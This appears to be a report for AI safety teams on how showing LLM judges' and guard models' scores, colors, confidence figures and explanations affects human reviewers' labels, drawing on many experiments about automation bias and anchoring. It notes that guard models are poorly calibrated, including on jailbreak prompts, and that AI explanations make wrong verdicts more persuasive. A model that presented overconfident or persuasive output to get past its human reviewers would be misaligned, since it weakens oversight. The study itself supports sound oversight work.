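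One group worked without AI. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of them saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag where the model would have recommended medical help.

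The table shows how much a suggestion of police help multiplied the odds that participants would call the police.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to 55%, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. Both groups followed recommendations from either model, but flags had a detectable effect only on clinicians, and only when the flags came from the unbiased model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls.

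Participants without AI showed no detectable bias. When clinicians saw the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. The results for non-experts were similar. When participants saw the biased model's flags instead, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias.

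There is strong evidence that people followed the biased flags less than the biased recommendations. For clinicians, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.57 to 1.33 for flags and 1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations, which don't overlap. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker. The interval for clinicians who saw biased flags is 0.76 to 1.65, so the disparity could still be as large as the one with recommendations.

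The weaker influence of flags also had a cost, since they passed on less of the unbiased model's advice.

For a safety team, changing "you should label this unsafe" to an "unsafe" badge might achieve little, because "unsafe" is already one of the labels the reviewer has to choose between. In the hotline experiment, a flag for risk of violence left participants to decide what to do about the risk. A note that a message asks for a gift card would be closer to that kind of flag. Wikipedia's "likely damaging" is also a description, yet moderators responded to it. That flag may have drawn their attention to particular edits, whereas the hotline participants had to decide on every call, flagged or not.

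### Color on its own

Neither the Wikipedia studies nor the hotline experiment isolated the effect of color. Wikipedia's colors change together with the wording, and Adam and colleagues varied only the wording. Few experiments have changed color alone while keeping the risk the same, and the available ones involve games, charts and maps, not safety review.

*Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments* describes an experiment in which 142 people inflated virtual balloons that could burst. Half the balloons were red and half were blue, and both colors were equally likely to burst. Participants burst an average of 5.74 red balloons and 6.13 blue ones, a small difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.03. The usual two-tailed test would give just over 0.05.

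A much broader review gives little reason to expect red to have a general effect. In *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined 299 reports of experiments that varied color in tasks involving emotion, attention or self-control. Most groups of related studies contained both positive and null results, and no particular color reliably improved or worsened performance. In applied settings, color sometimes changed where people looked, but it didn't consistently change what they believed or how well they performed overall.

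Boundaries between colors may matter more than any particular color. Risk matrices are grids that rank risks by likelihood and impact, usually with colored cells. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how people understand risk, found that people were biased toward moving a risk from one color to another. The bias was most common among highly numerate people. A safety team with this bias might choose a fix that moves a problem from red to orange over one that reduces harm more but leaves the problem red. The group recommends avoiding color when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. However, in a passage reproduced by *Color and Risk Evaluation*, the researchers call their evidence preliminary and note that the effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact.

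The shade of a color can also affect how serious a risk looks. In an earlier experiment, people underestimated wildfire risk when maps showed risk levels through transparency. Matzen (2025) followed this up in *Transparent Risks Revisited* and found evidence that people take darker shades to mean greater risk. If a tool's red badge is darker than its yellow one, reviewers may be responding partly to the darkness.

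Removing color has a drawback too, because people can misread a bare number. In focus groups described in *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, most health-care consumers assumed that a 16% risk was safe because it was not 75% or 80%. They became concerned only when they learned that 16% was high, and they found red a powerful way to convey this. A safety reviewer might likewise dismiss a harm score of 0.16, even if the typical conversation scores 0.01.

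Green may reassure people too much. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that two of the six people interviewed about traffic-light scales volunteered that the colors could be misinterpreted, and one worried that green might lead people to stop taking precautions. The interviews also suggested that people read the colors as a judgment about what should count as high or low risk. In a review tool, whoever set the cutoffs made that judgment, possibly with the size of the queue in mind.

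A safety team could measure how badge color affects its own reviewers by giving them the same conversations, with the same scores and wording, and randomly assigning each reviewer to see red, orange or gray badges. The three colors should be equally dark, so that any difference in the reviewers' labels comes from hue rather than darkness.

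## Confidence figures, explanations and highlights

A red badge doesn't show how confident the system is in its verdict, so some review tools add a confidence figure, a written explanation or highlights on the words that support the verdict, to help reviewers notice when it is wrong. In most experiments, these cues did not make people's decisions more accurate overall, and written explanations often made wrong verdicts more convincing. Notes that pointed out something people might have missed produced the clearest gains.

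### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the verdicts marked "90% sure", 90% should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

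ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of verdicts in a group and N is the total. Suppose an LLM judge labels 1,000 conversations. It reports 95% confidence on 800 labels and gets 760 of them (95%) right, so the gap is zero. It reports 80% confidence on the other 200 but gets only 120 of them (60%) right, so the gap is 20 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Even with an ECE this small, a reviewer looking at one of the 200 would trust the judge far too much.

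A confidence figure can be well calibrated without being useful. This judge is right 88% of the time overall, so if it displayed "88% sure" beside every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help reviewers tell which verdicts to doubt.

Now suppose the judge correctly reports 60% confidence on the 200 difficult conversations, and a reviewer working alone gets 75% of conversations right. If the reviewer accepts the 800 confident verdicts, decides the other 200 alone and still gets 75% of those right, the two together get 760 + 150 = 910 right, compared with 880 for the judge alone. If the reviewer also gets only 60% of those 200 right, the total is still 880. The confidence figure helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the judge on the conversations where the judge is unsure.

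Safety classifiers' confidence figures are often misleading. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They calculated each model's confidence from the relative probabilities it gave the two labels as its next word. For several models, most of these figures were between 90% and 100%. The researchers measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and consider anything above 10 points poor. Even the best models averaged 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. The error also varied widely between test sets. Llama-Guard's ranged from 9 points on one set of prompts to 68 on another.

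Calibration was also poor on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.93 on these prompts but an ECE of about 35 points, so a model can label prompts well and still give unreliable confidence figures. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a safety team would need to check. The team can often improve calibration by rescaling the confidence figures to fit a set of blind labels.

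### Confidence figures in experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers answered each question themselves, then chose whether to keep their answer or use the AI's. Those who saw the AI's confidence chose its answer more often when the figure was above 80%. This happened even when workers had to choose without seeing the AI's answer.

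The confidence figure influenced which answers workers accepted, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The likely reason, as in the example above, is that the AI was right more often than the workers at every level of confidence, so they gained nothing by relying on themselves when it was unsure. When it was confident, they usually agreed with it already. A reviewer may have the same problem with an ambiguous gift-card request, since whatever makes the judge unsure probably makes the reviewer unsure too.

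In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. More than 1,500 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. The gain was much smaller on the book reviews, where the AI was less often right about the reviews that people found difficult.

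These results support the idea that people and AI need to make different mistakes to help each other. They don't show that the confidence figure helped, because no group saw the AI's answer without it.

Some participants used the confidence figure as a personal cutoff. One reported accepting any answer above 85%, and others chose cutoffs from 65% to 100%. A safety reviewer with an 85% cutoff would accept nearly every verdict from a guard model that almost always reports at least 90% confidence.

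*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Overstated confidence could have this effect if people were otherwise rejecting too much good advice, but it would be a poor way to help reviewers find a judge's mistakes.

A displayed confidence figure can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 120 income predictions, 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average. In the second stage, people recorded their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence still moved toward the AI's, and it remained closer in the third stage, without the AI. Some people gave a second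 answer after seeing the AI's. Their confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 7.9 points in their first answers and 3.0 points in their final ones.

People's accuracy when working alone stayed at about 64%. Most were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages.

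Every group worked with an AI, so practice may explain some of the change. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. But people with unusually high or low averages tend to move toward the middle when measured again, with or without an AI.

The drift was weaker among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, but safety reviewers seldom get such feedback. The confidence reviewers report could partly reflect the judge's usual confidence, even if they report it before seeing the judge's verdict. This matters if a team uses reported confidence to decide which labels need a second opinion.

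### Written explanations and highlights

An explanation adds information if it helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but it is mainly persuasive if it makes them more willing to accept both.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations as well as confidence figures. For the beer and book reviews, the screen highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the admission questions, it showed a short written argument. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence did. On the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explaining the answer helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious.

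The researchers also tried showing support for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were not significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Of 409 sampled comments about how people had used the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

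Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasoning with highlights directly. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific and recognizing effort. Each person judged 20 responses on each of five screens, and GPT-4 had mislabeled four of the 20 on each screen. The table combines the results for tutors and online workers.

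| What the screen showed | Errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Errors when GPT-4 was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 78% | 12% | 75% |

The researchers call every error in the first column over-reliance, but people got 53% of those responses wrong without seeing GPT-4's label, so many of the errors would have happened anyway. Showing the label alone raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points. Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlights had no significant effect on either, though the study could have missed a small effect.

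On average, adding written reasoning raised the error rate by about 6 percentage points where GPT-4 was wrong and lowered it by about 3 where it was right. If those effects held elsewhere, reasoning would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, which gives an expected gain of just over 1 point, and the researchers found no significant change in overall accuracy.

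People took 6 to 7 seconds per response with the label alone and 10 to 13 seconds with either kind of explanation, so the explanations' extra persuasiveness did not come from people reading less.

Highlights had little effect in the tutoring study, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers about beer reviews. The difference may be due to length. A short response about praise takes seconds to read in full, whereas someone reading a longer review can stop at the highlighted sentence and miss a negative ending. The risk may therefore be greater in long conversations, where reviewers have the most reason to skim.

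Medical images allow another kind of highlight, a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested these maps on 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw its suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation or with both.

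Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants liked written explanations best and maps least. They also thought the AI with maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A safety team that chose its review screen based on reviewers' preferences could choose the most misleading one.

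Three radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was. Explanations helped most when their quality matched that of the advice. A poor explanation of a wrong suggestion could alert people to the mistake. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate text explanation, people agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than when they saw no explanation.

An explanation can be true and still support the wrong verdict. A note that scammers often ask intimate partners for gift cards might be correct, even if the user in the gift-card conversation is just short of money. The reviewer can confirm the note without learning whether this request is a scam. As models write more accurate explanations, reviewers will see fewer obvious errors that could help them notice a bad verdict.

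Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were more accurate when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, so written reasoning doesn't always mislead. The radiologists were solving difficult diagnostic puzzles, and the reasoning might have suggested possibilities they hadn't considered.

### Explanations for content moderators

Moderators can miss a harmful stereotype that a post implies but doesn't state. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether spelling out the stereotype would help. They had 454 online workers act as moderators and choose one of four actions, from allowing to blocking, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers saw explanations that named the targeted group and the implied stereotype, or said why the post was harmless. GPT-3.5 wrote one set of explanations, and two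 of the researchers, acting as experts, wrote the other.

| Explanations | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that looked toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Written by experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

On subtly toxic posts, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points and GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4. But GPT-3.5's explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, because accuracy fell on harmless posts that looked toxic. Both kinds of explanation increased the typical time per post from about 11 seconds to about 15.

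GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One post implied that people from Alabama marry their relatives, but GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of workers who saw that explanation labeled the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. The researchers reported that GPT-4 explained eight of the ten correctly, so more recent models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

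The expert explanations were always right, which makes their benefit hard to interpret. An explanation that names a group and a stereotype also reveals that the post is toxic, so workers may have been following a correct verdict instead of thinking more carefully. They certainly didn't follow it blindly, since workers with expert explanations got only 64% of the subtly toxic posts right, even if "allow" and a warning both count as "not toxic" and the two stricter actions as "toxic". A fairer test would include expert-quality explanations for wrong verdicts, which a review tool would sometimes show.

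Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, tried to choose information that reviewers didn't already have. They trained a language model to look for details in a text that would improve on an existing label. The value of a detail is the difference between two figures:

value = best possible accuracy with the label and the detail − best possible accuracy with the label alone

By this measure, even an important detail has no value if the label already reflects it. If annotators nearly always notice insults but sometimes overlook approval of violence, a note about that approval is worth more than one about the insults.

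In a test of the method, 232 people judged whether the last response in each of 28 human–AI conversations was toxic. This task is unusually close to AI safety review. Each person judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

| Added help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Another model's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% |
| Details chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% |
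| Details chosen to add to the existing label | 60.9% |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 56.7% to 65.1%, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. But according to the appendix, everyone in the experiment, including people with no added help, saw a label from one group of annotators, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a second cue, not how they judge conversations on their own.

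The low scores are also puzzling because that group's label matched the correct answer for 84.7% of conversations in the full dataset, so people who copied it should have scored far above 50%. The researchers don't explain the gap. The conversations in the test may have been unusually difficult, or participants may have distrusted the labels, since the added help was meant to catch labeling errors. Either way, participants can't have copied the labels as readily as annotators in earlier experiments accepted suggestions.

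"Correct" here means the majority vote of a larger pool of annotators. Someone who scored 50% may have had a different but reasonable view of what is toxic, and the successful details may have taught participants what the majority tended to object to. That would help a team that wants consistent labels more than one that wants independent opinions.

The format may also have contributed. The successful details came with an excerpt from the response and a sentence of explanation, which the direct verdict lacked. A note such as "promotes violence" also strongly implies a verdict. Researchers could separate these effects by presenting both sets of details in the same format and comparing results on conversations where the details point toward the wrong answer.

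### Cues that inform and cues that persuade

The evidence is strongest that a calibrated confidence figure can inform people if it varies between items. In the income experiment, such a figure changed which answers people accepted, even though they lacked the extra knowledge needed to benefit from it. A figure that is nearly always above 90% mostly persuades people. A written argument for the displayed verdict also mostly persuades, and it raised over-reliance in both the tutoring and chest X-ray studies. Highlights can point to relevant evidence, but they present one side of the case if they mark only the words that support the verdict.

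The most promising addition is a note giving details the reviewer has probably missed, though the evidence comes mainly from two experiments in which the notes also contained hints about the answer. For the gift-card conversation, it might help to tell the reviewer that the user has sent the same request to 12 people. A reviewer who can see only one conversation wouldn't know this, whereas a paragraph about romance scams would mostly repeat the reason for the flag.

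A team can test whether a cue helps its reviewers tell right verdicts from wrong ones or just makes them accept more of both. It can show every reviewer the verdict but show the cue to only a random half, then use blind labels for the same conversations to compare how often each half accepts right and wrong verdicts.

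## Showing the score before or after the reviewer decides

A team can hide the score until reviewers have recorded a judgment. In experiments, people who had to think before seeing an AI's suggestion followed fewer of its mistakes, but they were no more accurate overall, and some found the AI less useful. For a safety team, the main benefit may be the extra label, which records what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

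### Four orders

Suppose the gift-card conversation has an orange "unsafe" badge, and a reviewer working alone would have labeled it "safe".

If the queue shows a high scam score, the reviewer opens the conversation expecting a scam and then picks a label. If the score appears alongside the conversation instead, the reviewer may read the messages before noticing it, or see it first and then skim. In both cases, the team gets one label and can't tell what the reviewer would have chosen without the score.

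If the score comes after a first judgment, the reviewer reads the conversation with the score hidden and records an answer, such as "safe". The tool locks that answer and then shows the score. The reviewer then gives a second answer, either keeping "safe" or changing to "unsafe", and the team stores both. If the tool never shows a score, the reviewer records "safe" and moves on to the next conversation.

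| Order | Use of the final label | Use of the stored first label |
|---|---|---|
| Score first | Deciding what to do about the conversation | None stored |
| Score with the item | Deciding what to do about the conversation | None stored |
| Score after a first judgment | Deciding what to do about the conversation | Measuring the judge's errors and how far the score moved the reviewer |
| No score | Deciding what to do, without the judge's help, and measuring the judge's errors | The same as the final label |

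The stored first label is a blind label only if the reviewer had no hint of the score. A queue sorted from worst to mildest gives a hint, so the tool should shuffle it. Reviewers may also rush the first answer if they know they can change it a moment later. A team could discourage this by revealing the score for only a random subset of conversations, so that any first answer might be final.

Long exposure to the automated judge is harder to deal with, because it can influence even the answers reviewers give before seeing its score. In Li and colleagues' income experiment, such exposure influenced people's confidence.

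### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

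On some screens the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. On others, workers had to do one of the following:

- answer first, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said the AI was processing the image
- click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion

The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is an approximate calculation from the other two.

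| Screen | When the AI was wrong | On all questions | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately lowered workers' accuracy by 41 percentage points. The forcing designs recovered nearly half of that loss, reducing the share of workers who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But workers also seem to have rejected more of the correct suggestions, which would explain why their overall accuracy hardly changed.

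The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Even if the two work equally well, with a delay the reviewer doesn't record a label before seeing the score.

Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than the screens that showed the suggestion at once (2.64). They rated the forcing designs only slightly lower on trust and preference, and those differences could be due to chance. However, workers who liked and trusted a screen less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong. This is another reason not to choose a review screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

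Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing designs mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard. Among those people, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in the two groups, 21 and 17 points, so the evidence for a large difference between them is weak.

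### The same test with specialists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two of the four orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI output was a confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle beside scores of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

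| Result | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
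| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

"Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. The AI alone was right 94% of the time.

These results point in the same direction as those of the meal experiment. Radiologists who decided first followed the AI less, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects on accuracy nearly canceled out. But the differences in accuracy are small compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found that recording a prediction first improved accuracy only marginally.

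The order mattered most for less urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, 76% of diagnoses agreed with it if radiologists could see its output while deciding, compared with 65% if they decided first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers decided to make this comparison only after seeing their main results. Radiologists may have examined the urgent findings more carefully whatever the AI showed. If safety reviewers behave similarly, a displayed score may influence their decisions more on routine conversations than on obviously dangerous ones.

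Much like the Wikipedia studies, the study also looked for a jump at the cutoff, here 60%, in the chance that a radiologist marked a finding. The chance jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start and by 11 among those who decided first. The smaller jump is odd because the radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. After seeing the AI's output, they added only 47 of the findings it had flagged, about 4% of the flagged findings they judged.

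Some of the jump was therefore probably not caused by seeing the flag. The researchers' fitted lines may not have captured how quickly findings become more obvious around the cutoff. The 13-point difference between the two groups is a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 24 points. A safety team that looks for a jump at its own badge cutoff could check for the same problem by testing whether blind labels jump there too.

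Deciding first did not take longer on average, but the radiologists felt that it did. Those who decided first gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether the AI had made them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Some radiologists complained that ignoring a wrong flag was an extra step. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference in time.

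The equal times may not hold in safety review. Looking over the AI's output adds relatively little time when someone already spends three minutes on an X-ray, but a second screen could lengthen a ten-second message review by a large fraction.

### When the first judgment becomes an anchor

Reviewers who record a judgment before seeing the score may anchor on that judgment instead. After answering "safe", they may defend that answer and reject a correct score. Fogliato and colleagues list several reasons from psychology, including the effort people have already invested and their tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they think. Reopening a finished case also takes new effort. According to research they cite, people regret a decision more after reversing it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

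Their own results give the objection some support. The eight radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. In most cases they had nothing to revise, because the AI agreed with them. But even where it disagreed, they changed only about 5% of their answers.

Whether they were right to hold out depends on who was right in those disputes. The published percentages allow an estimate, because each finding has only two possible answers, present or absent, so exactly one side is right whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree. Consider 1,000 findings. The final diagnoses matched the AI on 890, leaving 110 disputes. The AI was right on 940 of the 1,000 and the radiologists on 900. If a is the number of disputes in which the AI was right and r the number in which the radiologist was right, then:

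a + r = 110

a − r = 940 − 900 = 40

This gives a = 75 and r = 35, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disputes. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labeled the image independently.

The radiologists rejected a lot of good advice whether they saw the AI's output from the start or only after deciding. Those who saw it from the start had 90 disputes per 1,000 findings, and the same calculation shows that the AI was right in 60 of them, again two-thirds. Showing the output earlier slightly reduced the number of disputes but didn't make the radiologists better at choosing when to overrule the AI. The order can explain only a small part of their under-reliance.

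Other studies have found that people readily give up a first answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants judged claims before and after seeing an AI's response, which was always correct. Their agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On matters of opinion, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found that between 40% and 90% of people moved toward the AI's verdict on health-related statements, depending on the statement and whether the verdict came with an explanation. Between 9% and 50% of participants changed sides or went from having no opinion to having one.

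As in the 2021 experiment on rearrest predictions, asking people for a second answer may itself have encouraged them to change their first one. Even so, this many people would probably not have switched if recording an answer generally made people stick to it.

Expertise is probably the best explanation for the difference. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were reading the kind of image they read at work. People checking unfamiliar health claims had much less reason to trust their first answer. Safety reviewers could behave like either group, sticking with their own judgment on a familiar type of scam but deferring to the score on a conversation about chemistry they don't understand.

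The objection also applies only to the final label. To measure how often its LLM judge is wrong, a team can use the stored first label, regardless of how stubbornly the reviewer defended it afterwards.

For the decision about the conversation itself, the team could send disputes to another person who has seen neither the first label nor the score, so nobody has to reverse their own judgment. Going by the radiologists' figures, 11% of items would need another reading. That person would have to settle more than about 68% of the disputes correctly to do better than adopting the AI's answer every time, which may be difficult because disputed items are often the hardest.

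If the judge is usually right and the team only needs good decisions, showing the score with the item may work as well as any other order, and reviewers will probably like it more. If the team needs to know what reviewers think independently of the judge, it has to record their judgments before showing the score or hide the score entirely.

### Asking reviewers for reasons

A team could also ask reviewers to justify their labels. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* that an AI's influence disappeared when people did this. Their AI was unusual because it learned from one person's ratings to predict how that same person would rate other tweets, rather than trying to determine whether a tweet was true.

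Participants rated three sets of 26 tweets about Covid-19 as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers used the first set to train two identical copies of the AI for each person. They hid one copy's predictions of the person's ratings on the second set, and showed the other copy's predictions beside the tweets in the third. Both copies kept learning from the person's answers, and the researchers compared how often the person agreed with each. They did not ask people to rate the same tweet before and after seeing a prediction, because they expected people to stick to their first answers.

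People agreed with the AI more when they could see its predictions, and the influence grew over time. Sensible use of advice doesn't explain this well, because the AI had learned about each person's views only from that person's own answers. The influence may have grown partly because a displayed prediction affected a person's answer, the AI learned from that answer, and its next predictions became easier to agree with. A team that retrains its LLM judge on labels from reviewers who see the judge's verdicts could create a similar loop.

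The influence disappeared when participants explained their ratings, but writing reasons may not have been what protected them. They had to give reasons for at least three tweets in each set and could apparently choose which ones. If they chose tweets they already had firm opinions about, the prediction would have had little effect on those ratings anyway. Choosing the tweets at random would give much stronger evidence. Participants also always saw the predictions in the last set, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison.

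Fogliato and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, under which radiologists would explain their decision only when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That could backfire by making it easier to agree than to disagree, and participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment made fewer corrections when agreeing was easier. A safety team could avoid this by asking for reasons on a random sample of conversations, whichever label the reviewer chose.

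### Warnings and required choices

Warning reviewers about anchoring is easier than changing when they see the score or asking them for reasons, but it seems to do little. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning on six analysts who were identifying topics in Missouri school improvement plans. In the warning, the researchers explained anchoring, told the analysts that earlier annotators had shown it, and asked them to be "extra critical".

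| What the analysts saw | Agreement with the LLM | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.6% | 74 |
| The LLM's suggestions | 73.4% | 71 |
| The suggestions and a warning | 71.4% | 90 |

The suggestions raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by only 2 points. Analysts were also fastest with the warning, although checking more carefully would probably have slowed them down. They did those passages last, so practice may explain the speed. Only five analysts labeled each passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warning.

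The warning also showed no sign of working in an earlier stage of the study. Pairs of analysts drew up their own lists of topics, some after seeing a list from the LLM. In the pair who received the LLM's list with a warning, 7 of their 11 topics matched it, compared with 3 of 8 for the pair who received it without a warning.

Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts used each topic with and without suggestions, although agreement with the LLM rose. These can both happen if suggestions lead people to add a topic to one passage and drop it from another, leaving the total unchanged. A safety team that tracked only how many scams its reviewers found each week could miss anchoring for the same reason.

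Another simple measure is to make reviewers choose a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the LLM judge's. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing AI applications, such as chatbots that answer staff questions about human resources. Reviewers see the judge's suggested label and highlighted claims, but must select a label from the full set of options. The developers adopted this rule to reduce automation bias.

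The tool's three-week pilot, with eight testers and about 40 human-reviewed outputs, did not show that the rule works. It collected feedback on the tool but did not compare the rule with an approve button. An LLM judge can contribute to the automated score only if it agrees well enough with reviewers' labels. If the suggested labels influenced reviewers, a poor judge could pass that check more easily.

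Requiring reviewers to select a label may prevent careless approval, because agreeing and disagreeing with the judge then take about the same number of clicks. But the anchor remains on the screen, so reviewers can still read the suggested label and select the matching option, as workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment often did.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also puts some weight on awareness of automation bias, but it does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will now apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A safety-review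 tool would fall under Article 14 only if it counted as high-risk. If its provider did no more than warn reviewers about automation bias, the school-plan results suggest that most of the anchoring would remain.

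## How anchored labels distort accuracy figures

Labels from reviewers who saw an LLM judge's verdicts can make the judge look much more accurate than it is, and having several people label each item doesn't reveal the problem. The size of the effect depends on how often reviewers defer to the judge.

### Agreement with the judge

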